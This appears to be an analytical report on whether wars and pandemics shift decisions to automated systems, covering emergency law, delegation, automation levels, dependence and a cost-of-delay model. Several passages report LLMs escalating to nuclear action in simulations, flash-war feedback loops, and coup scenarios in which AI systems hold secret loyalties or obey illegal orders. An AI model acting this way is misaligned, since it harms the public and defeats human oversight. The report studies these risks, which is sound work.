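# Would a Pandemic or War Make Societies Hand Control to Automated Systems?

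## What handing over control in an emergency means

An emergency is a sudden threat, such as a war, epidemic, earthquake or financial panic, that seems to need action faster than normal procedure allows. Governments tend to respond by moving authority to whoever can act quickest, which has mostly meant away from parliaments and courts and towards presidents, ministers and generals. For some tasks, an automated system can now act quickest, meaning software or a machine that makes or carries out decisions using rules or a trained model. This raises the question of whether a pandemic, war or similar shock would move authority to machines as well.

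The question has three parts: whether people become more willing to let an automated system decide, whether control actually moves to such systems, and whether it comes back when the threat has passed. The answers can differ. For example, a ministry can install a system that most citizens dislike, or a frightened population can welcome automation that nobody has built yet.

### States of emergency

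A state of emergency is a legal declaration that gives a government powers it lacks in normal times, usually for a limited period. France was the first modern nation state to write provisions for one into its constitution, in 1795. By 2013, 171 countries had them, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency: An Economic Analysis*. That is about 90 percent of constitutions, up from less than 60 percent in 1850. Countries rarely drop the provisions for good. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments declared one on health grounds during the Covid-19 pandemic.

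A declaration of emergency typically lets the executive suspend rights to move, assemble and strike, censor the press, and use soldiers at home. Many constitutions also let the head of state issue decrees. The accepted grounds for a declaration have widened. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that named disasters as a reason rose from 6.9 percent in 1950 to 37.6 percent in 2017. By 2017, 81 percent let the head of state make the declaration, though a little over half required another body to approve it. Rules for ending an emergency are less consistent. In republican Rome, emergency authority lapsed after six months. Of the constitutions surveyed for 2017, only 35.9 percent both set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension.

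All these figures describe constitutional text, so they leave out ordinary statutes and the decrees that governments issue during an emergency. The larger gap for this report is that they don't show whether officials hand decisions to software. The chapter lists six questions that every emergency constitution has to answer, and most concern which office may declare the emergency, end it, monitor it or exercise the powers. A health ministry can give a decision to software without changing the answer to any of them. Counting declarations is therefore a poor way to track how power moves to machines, though it does help track how power moves between people.

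### Delegation and loss of control

Delegation means giving another person, body or system the right to decide, while keeping the right to take it back. Using a computer to add a column of figures does not count. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly defines delegation as including the handover of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let AI agents act through their online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition because an arrangement nobody can revoke starts to look like a transfer.

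Ministers delegate every day, but delegation becomes a loss of control only when whoever delegated can no longer set the goal, see what is done to pursue it, or take the decision back. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, reach a similar list from principal-agent theory, the study of how one party gets another to act on its behalf. For any government task given to AI, they ask whether officials can understand the AI's decisions and reverse the delegation, and whether anyone can challenge the results.

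A government can keep the right to reverse a handover of control but lose the ability to do so. Wuttke and his co-authors describe how a government that runs down its own staff in favour of an automated system loses the skill it would need to do without the system, even though it can still legally cancel the contract. A similar problem can arise when a decision is being made. Economists distinguish formal authority (who signs) from real authority (who controls the information and the initiative). *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority over managers who still sign everything.

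### What it takes to be in control

If a society can lose control while its formal rules stay the same, we need a definition of control that does not depend on those rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. The paper derives four conditions from this definition, which are easiest to follow with an example.

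In a hypothetical respiratory pandemic, a regional health authority has 40 spare ventilators, and six hospitals request a total of 70. Every few hours, the authority must decide where to send the ones it has.

To be in control, a body must first be able to set and change its goals. For example, it may start by trying to save the most lives this week, then decide to hold back ten machines for a town where infections are climbing. A body can lose this ability and still exist. Chin and colleagues mention a government that cannot pass laws because a pandemic prevents it from convening.

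It also needs a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop breaks at sensing if bed counts arrive a day late, at deciding if a coordinator freezes when faced with too many options, and at intervening if a lorry arrives after the patient has died.

Control also requires enough capacity to respond to whatever the environment produces. Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, call this requisite variety. Their military example is a missile defence that can shoot down any one incoming missile but fails against a thousand at once. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. If a rule forbids sending ventilators across a county line, the authority may have 40 in stock but can effectively use fewer.

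Finally, the goals of the parts must roughly match the goal of the whole system. Each hospital wants to cover its own patients, so one that fears a shortage has a reason to ask for fifteen ventilators when it needs ten. Dispatch software that measures need by requests will favor hospitals that exaggerate, however well it works otherwise.

An emergency tends to strain both the loop and capacity, because too much happens at once and there is too little time to look at it. Automation is attractive because it seems likely to help with both, though software can only speed up and coordinate the use of ventilators, not add more of them. The harm, if any, is more likely to be to goal-setting and alignment. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off of this kind, in which giving part of a system more freedom lets it deal with more disturbances but also leaves more room for it to work at cross-purposes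 with the whole.

Handing over decisions can therefore increase control. An authority that lets software route ventilators may lose control of individual shipments but get much better at keeping patients alive, just as a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. For Chin and colleagues, control is relative to who has it and at what level, so saying that "society lost control" in a crisis is incomplete, because a hospital director may have lost control while the health minister gained it.

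However, Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it includes missed trains and lost elections, and they say that nobody can have complete control. In that sense, every emergency involves a loss of control almost by definition, with or without machines. The previous section used a narrower test, which was whether whoever delegated a decision can still set the goal, see what happens, and take the decision back. That test is better for asking what automation in particular has changed, while Chin and colleagues' wider framework is more useful for understanding why a government would want to delegate. They also cite a list of seven "keys", or domains of power, that governments may hand over to deal with a crisis.

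### Four degrees of automation

How much an automated system decides is a matter of degree, and four degrees will be enough here.

In *decision support*, the system recommends and a person formally decides. The authority's software forecasts demand overnight and suggests sending twelve ventilators to the northern hospital. The duty coordinator telephones the hospital and writes an order for eight instead.

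Under *human approval*, often called having a person "in the loop", the system acts only after a person says yes. The software now drafts the transfer order and books the lorry itself, but nothing moves until the coordinator accepts.

Under *human supervision*, or "on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. The software dispatches the lorry, while the coordinator watches a screen and can cancel any shipment before it leaves.

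In *autonomous operation*, the system, once activated, acts without a person approving each action or being able to stop it. For example, the authority switches the software on for the night and reads the log in the morning, though there may still be an off switch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role. At the top level, the user is an "observer" who can monitor the agent and shut it down in an emergency but cannot otherwise take part.

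It matters a great deal what happens if the coordinator does nothing. Under decision support or approval, the ventilators stay where they are, but under supervision the system sends them anyway. If twenty transfers come up in an hour, she has three minutes for each and may not reach them all. Many people are tired or overloaded in an emergency, and a coordinator in that state will delay transfers under the first two arrangements but let them go unchecked under supervision.

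Other fields divide the scale at nearly the same points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software security, distinguishes approved, bounded and full autonomy, and restricts bounded autonomy to reversible actions with limited consequences. That restriction is sensible but hard to apply, because an action can become harder to reverse as it proceeds. The authority can recall a ventilator far more easily while it is on a lorry than once a patient is using it. In military usage, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" its operator-supervised ones. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

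The degree of automation depends on procedure as well as hardware. Just Security describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission on their own. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. The same drone could run at a higher degree of automation if somebody changed the procedure. In a crisis, a move from human approval to human supervision may therefore need no new machine, purchase or vote.

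*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where human approvals are a formality, an AI agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or policy specifies. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Chin and colleagues describe an approval process that failed without any emergency or time pressure. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly helped to write. Many Koreans read it as mockery of the democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without approval.

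High automation and loss of control are different things. A thermostat runs all winter without anyone approving its actions, but the householder who can change the setting still controls the temperature. A coordinator who accepts every draft order because she has no time to read it has much less control than her job title suggests.

### Willingness and its imitations

In this report, people count as willing to hand over a decision when they know an automated system would make it, have a workable alternative, and still favour the handover. Three other conditions look like willingness to an outside observer.

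*Acquiescence* means that nobody objects. The six hospitals may accept the software's allocations without complaint because they are busy, or because complaining about ventilators in a pandemic looks petty, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would choose.

*Compulsion* means that no alternative seems to exist. The authority's planners may all be ill, or it may have dismissed them years ago. The dependency that Wuttke and colleagues describe leads toward compulsion, because each year of relying on a system makes it less of a choice to rely on it the next year.

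*Ignorance* means that the public does not know an automated system is making the decisions. Patients' families may think a doctor decided where the machines went. Chin and colleagues note that people who receive automated recommendations on digital platforms may not realise that AI is involved.

The line between choosing to hand over control and being compelled to is blurred. Emergencies always narrow the options, and a coordinator who could make the allocation by hand, but six hours too late, has an alternative of a sort. A partial test is to see what the authority does once the planners recover. If it still prefers the software, that suggests it was willing; if it goes back to the old method at once, it probably acted out of necessity. The test fails where the old method no longer exists.

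### Whose willingness, and what would show a change

Three groups' willingness to hand over control matters: the public, the officials who authorise a system, and the operators who rely on it from day to day. One group can become more willing without the others, and the evidence differs for each.

The natural way to study public attitudes is to ask comparable people the same question before, during and after an emergency, stating plainly what the system would do and who would decide if it didn't. Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom with short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, some handled by people and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Descriptions that highlighted the risks (decisions nobody could assess, reverse or contest) sharply lowered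 both. A pollster who asked only about trust could therefore report rising acceptance among people who also felt they were losing control. The experiment did not involve an emergency, but surveys about emergencies could also measure trust and perceived control separately.

If officials became more willing to hand over control, the change would appear in their rules, authorisations, exemptions and waivers. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. It exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by engaging equipment rather than people. Officials accepted more automation for moments when time is short, but they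 did so in advance, as standing policy, rather than becoming more willing during an attack.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because high-level officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A run of such waivers after the outbreak of a war would be good evidence that officials had become readier to authorise these weapons, or at least that they felt they had to. An absence of reviews would be harder to interpret. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review, which could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review wherever one did. The rules may also change, as Just Security reports that the White House has told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days.

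Operators show their willingness to hand over control by how they handle the system's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long they take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. In the ventilator case, suppose the coordinator rejected one draft order in five in January and one in fifty in April. She may have come to rely on the software, but the software may also have improved, or she may have had forty seconds for each order instead of five minutes. To help separate these explanations, the paper also suggests inserting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and checking whether the reviewer catches them. If she misses errors in April that she would have caught in January, her scrutiny has weakened, whether or not the software has improved. Determining whether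 she is willing or merely exhausted would require repeating the test on a quiet day.

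## The argument that crises transfer control to machines

Several researchers expect emergencies to move decisions to automated systems even if nobody comes to like such systems any better. On their view, a minister or general who would rather keep a decision hands it over because every other choice looks worse at the time, and then finds it hard to take back. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Delay becomes costly.
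2. Too few people are available to decide, or they decide too slowly.
3. Governments suspend checks that would normally slow a handover.
4. A rival may automate first.
5. Dependence on the system makes withdrawing it costly.

Four of the five steps are empirical claims about what happens in emergencies. The other, about rivals, is only partly empirical, since a government may automate because of a false belief about its rival. How bad a mistake is compared with a delay is a value judgement, and none of the five steps settles it.

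### Handing over the keys

*Handing Over the Keys to the City* (2026), by Chiodo, Mbeva, Müller, Hoyer and Snell, is the version of the argument that deals most directly with governments. Its subtitle, "When Governments May Inadvertently Solve One Crisis with a Bigger One", summarizes its thesis. It sets out seven "keys", or domains of power: technological, political, legal, treasury, market, scientific and moral. A government that hands over a key may lose control in that domain. Chin and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with this one, cite it for the seven keys.

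In a hypothetical pandemic, a government would hand over a treasury key if it let software decide which firms received emergency loans, and a moral key if it let a formula decide which patients went without a ventilator. It would hand over a scientific key if officials treated one forecasting model's output as settling which measures were necessary.

In this account, the new holder of a key need not be a machine. A government can hand its treasury key to a central bank or its political key to a general. Chin and colleagues leave to further work how AI might cause a loss of control in each of the seven domains, so the list shows where control could be lost but is not evidence that software has taken it.

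They apply the metaphor to AI in one case, war. In their view, earlier military tools changed only what an army could do, while AI also affects what it decides to do. They worry that states will bring AI into those decisions because of merely perceived threats, which the firms selling the tools may have exaggerated. This criticism of the decision to automate doesn't undermine the prediction that crises transfer control to machines, because a perceived threat can lead states to hand over control as easily as a real one.

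Fear of losing control can also push a government away from machines. Chin and colleagues imagine a state whose AI monitoring system on a tense border starts making too many errors. Feeling that it has lost control of the border, the government sends in a battle-ready force while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state sees this as aggression, so a fixable technical fault leads to a risk of war. The government has again responded to one problem by creating a bigger one, but here decisions pass from software to soldiers. The tendency to over-react in a crisis therefore does not explain why machines in particular should gain control, and the argument relies on speed to explain that.

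### Speed

Whether delay is actually harmful in an emergency depends on the decision, even though it seems harmful almost by definition. The crew of a missile defence battery may have a minute or two before impact, while an official buying ventilators from abroad during an emergency can usually spend an afternoon checking the contract. The argument is much stronger for the battery than for the contract, and anyone applying it to a whole government would have to show how many of its decisions are as urgent as the battery's.

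People may make decisions too slowly because the threat moves fast or because there are too few people to make them. An epidemic can cause that shortage by itself, since it creates more decisions and makes some of the decision-makers ill. Automation can also add to the pressure it was meant to relieve. Chin and colleagues describe a loop in which algorithms raise the expected pace of work, so people need more algorithms to keep up.

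Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made an early military version of this argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that if AI speeds up combat, commanders who insist on making decisions themselves will fall behind and come under pressure to let AI decide more. The paper warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Chin and colleagues note that those algorithms were not even AI.

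Armed forces want to make decisions faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect information across land, sea, air and other domains. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, where it is supposed to organise and analyse incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide sooner. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

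The strategy presents AI as decision support for commanders. For this to become a transfer of control, commanders would have to stop questioning what the system recommends. Chin and colleagues say that users often defer to flawed recommendations under great time pressure, or when it is unclear who has authority to intervene. They also cite a US major general, William Taylor, who was reported in 2025 to be consulting ChatGPT on leadership decisions because it helped him "make decisions at the right time". That is good evidence that a senior officer valued speed, but he asked for advice and still made the decisions himself. It is also unclear how much speed the Pentagon has gained so far. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on the version of the strategy that includes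 allies.

### Checks and rivals

In normal times, a ministry that wants a faster automated system may have to run a tender, answer questions in parliament and defend itself in court, and any of these can take longer than an emergency lasts. Chatham House, the London policy institute, studied the responses to three earlier global crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, for lessons about governing AI. It concluded that a crisis may allow bold action that is not feasible at other times, but does not guarantee progress on governance or good practice. A government could use a crisis to waive the rules on automated decisions, or to pass stricter ones that industry had blocked for years.

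Secrecy can weaken checks even when no one formally suspends them. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* argues that when a government classifies the means of verifying a military AI system, oversight comes to depend on trust in the executive instead of public accountability. War makes this more likely because it gives governments better reasons to classify information.

People who make this argument can also point to Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*, which the Independent Institute cites for the claim that responses to emergencies often increase government power permanently. But Higgs's ratchet effect concerns power moving to governments, not machines. A health minister with new powers and plenty of staff could still have people make every decision. The ratchet effect would transfer control to machines only if the office that gained power had too few people to exercise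 it.

According to this argument, rivalry leaves governments without the option of waiting. The Toda Peace Institute reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this case in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He argued that fully autonomous weapons, combined with AI-enabled surveillance and manipulation of information, could give a structural advantage to governments willing to use them without constraint. Democracies would be at a disadvantage because of their procedures and oversight. A democratic government that accepted this could come to see its own checks as a weakness and be more willing to suspend them.

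Two governments that both prefer human approval could in principle agree to keep it, but neither could easily tell whether the other had kept its word. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which gave both sides a physical result they could check. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

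Human approval is probably harder to verify than many other limits on AI. The same machine can run with more or less human involvement depending on the operator's procedure, as Anduril's Altius drones showed. An inspector who examined a drone would learn little about who was choosing its targets a month later. Chin and colleagues call arms races of this kind prisoner's dilemmas, because each side has a reason to automate regardless of what the other does, though both may end up in more danger.

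A frightened rival can also turn to sabotage instead of automating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which, as Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, states answer an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A credible threat of sabotage might slow a race, but it concerns attempts by one state to dominate all the others. A country that lets software fire its air defences is not attempting this, so the threat would probably do little to restrain the smaller handovers that most emergencies involve.

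### Dependence

The four steps so far explain why control might move to machines during an emergency, but not why it would stay there. *Superintelligence Strategy* explains this by an erosion of control, in which people gradually cede decisions to AI, through steps that each look sensible, until they rely on it too heavily to withdraw. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that firms that keep people in a job lose business to firms that automate it, and that as machines do more of the work, people lose the skills they would need to take it back.

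Some evidence suggests that people lose skills this way. In an experiment by Chin and colleagues, participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. The participants then solved 57 percent of the test problems, against 73 percent for people who never had the assistant. In another study, doctors who had been using AI continually during colonoscopies found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Neither study involved an emergency, and neither shows how quickly people recover with practice, but they suggest that an agency's staff could lose skills during a long emergency.

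Companies can sometimes reverse automation. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and the firm cut its headcount. Service then got worse, especially on unusual cases, and Klarna admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. It could rehire because plenty of people know how to answer customers. An army that had stopped training air defence officers would need years to replace them.

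Klarna also automated without a crisis, which is a weakness in the argument. If ordinary competition already pushes firms and armies to automate, they might have adopted the same systems anyway, and the crisis would only have affected the timing. Showing that a crisis caused the transfer would require evidence that automation sped up when the emergency began, or that it extended to decisions that would not have been automated through competition alone.

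Wartime emergencies have made countries dependent on technology, though not always on a machine's decisions. *Resistance Technologies* (2025), on tools for use in crises, discusses Ukraine's reliance on the satellite internet service Starlink after the Russian invasion. The paper warns that a single company, and in effect Elon Musk, controls Starlink, and that Musk can make decisions on behalf of the entire Ukrainian population. Starlink carries messages and does not decide where to send troops, but Ukraine still lost some control to the service's owner. A ministry that adopted an automated decision system could easily hand control to its supplier in the same way, while thinking it had delegated to software.

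Relying on a few suppliers creates another risk. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' paid access to large language models in 2025. If hospitals, ports and ministries all came to rely on the same model, one fault could stop them all at once, which would do the most harm in an emergency.

Tools that officials adopt in haste are often bad. *Resistance Technologies* notes that developers tend to neglect crisis technology until a crisis arrives, and then produce rushed and brittle solutions. Even a bad tool can stay in use afterwards if everything else comes to depend on it. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation that has spent heavily on an AI system built around certain goals may hesitate to change those goals, because it would also have to replace the system.

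A crisis can also hit a society that already depends on automated systems. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* describes the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, whose government has issued biometric identity cards to more than a million people and built central digital systems for population records, payroll and public services. Between February and April 2026, 809 drone and missile attacks hit the region. The case illustrates how hard it could be to withdraw from such systems, although the attacks were not why the government adopted them. If an attack disables a central payroll system, officials will want to restore it by pay day rather than debate whether to keep it.

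Repeated crises might deepen this dependence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes a "capacity inversion problem". Institutions in constant crisis invest in responding quickly and neglect deep expertise, so they become skilled at reacting to harms they no longer know how to prevent. If that is right, the last step of the argument leads back to the first, because poor prevention produces more emergencies in which delay is harmful.

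### How costly must delay be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument from speed works. Suppose a machine makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, while people do so 2 percent of the time but take 10 minutes longer. Each wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm.

The machine's expected cost per decision is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. For people it is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, plus 10 times the cost of a minute's delay. The machine is therefore preferable once a minute of delay costs more than

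(0.05 − 0.02) × 1,000 / 10 = 3.

In calm times, when a minute costs 1, using people costs 30 and using the machine costs 50. If a crisis raises the cost of a minute to 10, using people costs 120 and using the machine still costs 50. For this reason alone, a competent official who in January wanted to leave the decision to people could hand it to the machine in March, even though the machine has not improved and nobody has to trust it more.

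However, a crisis rarely changes only the cost of delay. It may also put the machine in conditions its designers didn't prepare it for. If its error rate rises to 15 percent, the threshold becomes (0.15 − 0.02) × 1,000 / 10 = 13, and a delay cost of 10 no longer justifies the handover. Mistakes may also become more harmful. If each one does four times as much harm, with the error rate still at 5 percent, the threshold is (0.05 − 0.02) × 4,000 / 10 = 12, and people are again the better choice.

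| Situation | Machine error | Human error | Cost of an error | Cost of a minute | Expected cost, machine | Expected cost, people | Threshold per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| Crisis, only delay changes | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 120 | 3 |
| Crisis, unfamiliar conditions | 15% | 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 150 | 120 | 13 |
| Crisis, costlier mistakes | 5% | 2% | 4,000 | 10 | 200 | 180 | 12 |
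| Crisis, exhausted staff | 5% | 6% | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 160 | None |

A crisis therefore favours the machine only if urgency rises by a larger factor than the harm from mistakes. In this example the factor must be more than three times as large, because people start with an advantage. A minute of delay in calm conditions does 1 unit of harm, and the threshold for favouring the machine is 3. When mistakes became four times as harmful, urgency rose tenfold, but it needed to rise more than twelvefold.

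The last row of the table, which favours the machine, may be realistic because people make more mistakes in a crisis. If exhausted staff get 6 percent of decisions wrong, the machine is both faster and more accurate, so there is no threshold to cross. A backlog has a milder effect. If it makes people 30 minutes slower than the machine instead of 10, the threshold falls from 3 to 1. Adding enough staff to cut the delay to 2 minutes would raise the threshold to 15. An emergency's effect on staff can therefore matter as much as its effect on the software.

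Averages can also hide rare disasters. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who put five language models in charge of imaginary countries that could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models showed some initial escalation, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In a later study of twelve newer models, Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Both studies used simulations and models that companies have since replaced, so the frequencies are a poor guide to current systems. Rare disasters still affect the sum, however. Suppose one machine decision in a thousand sets off a disaster with a loss of 200,000, on top of the ordinary errors. That adds 200 to the expected loss from each decision and raises the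 threshold from 3 to 23.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of keeping emergency automation ready between emergencies. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines a similar choice in software networks with no central operator, whose designers must decide in advance whether anyone may override the system in an emergency. A fast and powerful override limits losses, but it can disrupt users who had nothing to do with the incident. It also has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong, because people must trust whoever holds it. In the simple crisis above, the machine saves 70 per decision. If keeping the power available costs 7,000 a year, the machine must make at least 100 such decisions a year to break even.

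On these figures alone, the handover should be temporary. When the crisis ends and a minute costs 1 again, people are cheaper by 20 per decision, so the official should take the decision back. Dependence on the machine can prevent this in two ways. First, if switching back costs 100,000, it pays off only after 5,000 decisions, and an official with a one-year budget may not count savings that come after that year. Second, if the staff have lost so much practice that they now make as many mistakes as the machine, the threshold falls to zero, and the machine is cheaper even in calm periods until somebody pays to retrain them.

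## Three opposing views and where they disagree

The claim that crises transfer control to machines, or the *crisis argument*, has three main rivals. On the *leader view*, crises give power to presidents and generals, and machines are only their instruments. On the *restraint view*, a crisis can lead governments to put tighter limits on machines. On the *competition view*, firms and states hand decisions to machines in ordinary times too, so a crisis makes little difference. The views overlap, and some concern different kinds of crisis, so more than one could be right.

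### Crises empower leaders, and machines are their instruments

A president who declares a state of emergency gains the right to give new orders, but still needs soldiers to staff the roadblocks and civil servants to freeze the bank accounts, and either can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end a leader's need for these people. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and this dependence spreads power through a society.

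More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had one. Forethought attributes this to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same. A general who wants to seize power therefore has to persuade officers to join a coup they expect their colleagues to resist. An automated force has no such loyalty or expectation, and follows whatever priorities its designers gave it.

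In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him, and fear of falling behind the rival leaves little time to argue. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. This could make a coup possible even if nobody was planning one when the army bought the robots. The army could still have many human soldiers, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

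Officials matter more in a slower kind of takeover, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power from inside the political system. Civil servants can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or expose it. Replacing them with software designed to carry out the leader's orders would remove these safeguards, and the danger would be greatest in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Automation would also let a government use legal powers that it lacks the staff to exercise. A curfew that police can enforce only in city centres becomes much harsher if software monitors every street. Strikes would also lose their force, because the government could replace the strikers with automated systems.

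The leader view concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks depended on AI far more advanced than any that then existed, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. The leader view is therefore a forecast. The history of coups supports its premise that seizing power has required cooperation, but cannot show that machines will remove that requirement.

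Forethought accepts much of the crisis argument. It expects AI deployments to get less scrutiny in emergencies. A war could rush military deployments, and a pandemic or natural disaster could prompt a head of state to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight. A military that fears for its country's survival may see a badly vetted system as the lesser evil. The disagreement is about who gains. According to the crisis argument, a minister who automates a decision tends to lose control of it, while on the leader view, the minister gains control over everyone whose cooperation used to be necessary.

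Automation can also lead to an emergency. In another scenario, a head of state who already has exclusive use of powerful AI launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. A researcher who found that emergencies and automation often occurred together would have to check which came first.

The person who gains control may not be the one who gives the orders in public. Forethought also warns of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. The chief executive of an AI company could have such a system built, and it could then build others with the same loyalty, including military ones. A general commanding those military systems would not know that they served the executive.

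A defender of the crisis argument can reply that a machine is no longer just a tool when its orders conflict. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law allows. If a president and a parliament both claim command of an automated army, the army's programming determines who governs, perhaps in a way its designers never considered. To prevent coups, Forethought also wants autonomous military systems to judge for themselves whether orders are legal and sometimes refuse them, even when a leader insists they are legal. That may be a good safeguard, but it gives machines a power to refuse orders that used to belong to soldiers.

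Other remedies leave the veto with people. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officials, and that no one person command enough of these systems to stage a coup. These rules fit the leader view better because they treat the machine as a tool and divide control of it. But they also slow decisions, so in an emergency they would face the pressure that the crisis argument describes.

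### Crises can tighten restraint

A crisis could also turn governments against the technology. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House study of three past crises, argues that a disaster caused by AI could lead to international limits that governments now refuse. According to the study, they refuse for different reasons. The United States sees no need to bind its own AI industry by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Other countries fear losing investment or access to the technology. Regulators are also weak compared with the firms they oversee. By the study's estimate, the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

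A disaster makes the harm of doing nothing visible, which can persuade the people who blocked action before or help others overrule them. Wilkinson and colleagues name four things that determine whether new rules follow. Leaders must present the event as a shared threat, and somebody with recognised authority must be able to act. Institutions must exist to turn decisions into rules, and enough governments and companies must want the rules to last.

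The study covers crises that AI causes, such as a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, or an autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target and starts a conflict. In a pandemic or an ordinary war, AI is more likely to look like part of the solution. The restraint view and the crisis argument could therefore both be correct. A government might restrict a technology after it causes a disaster, then rush it into service during a crisis it didn't cause. The hardest case to predict would be a war in which a country's own autonomous weapons defended it but also made a terrible mistake.

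Wilkinson and colleagues take their evidence from other fields. The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit every major economy at once. Central banks and finance ministries used extraordinary powers to stop it from spreading. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the world's financial system, and the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. They also began to score banks by how much their failure would endanger the whole system, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

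This last reform complicates the idea of restraint because it tightened limits on banks partly by replacing a supervisor's discretion with a formula. A crisis can evidently make an industry more accountable while leaving fewer decisions to individual officials. The reforms also gave some countries much more influence than others. Poorer states had little say in writing the rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

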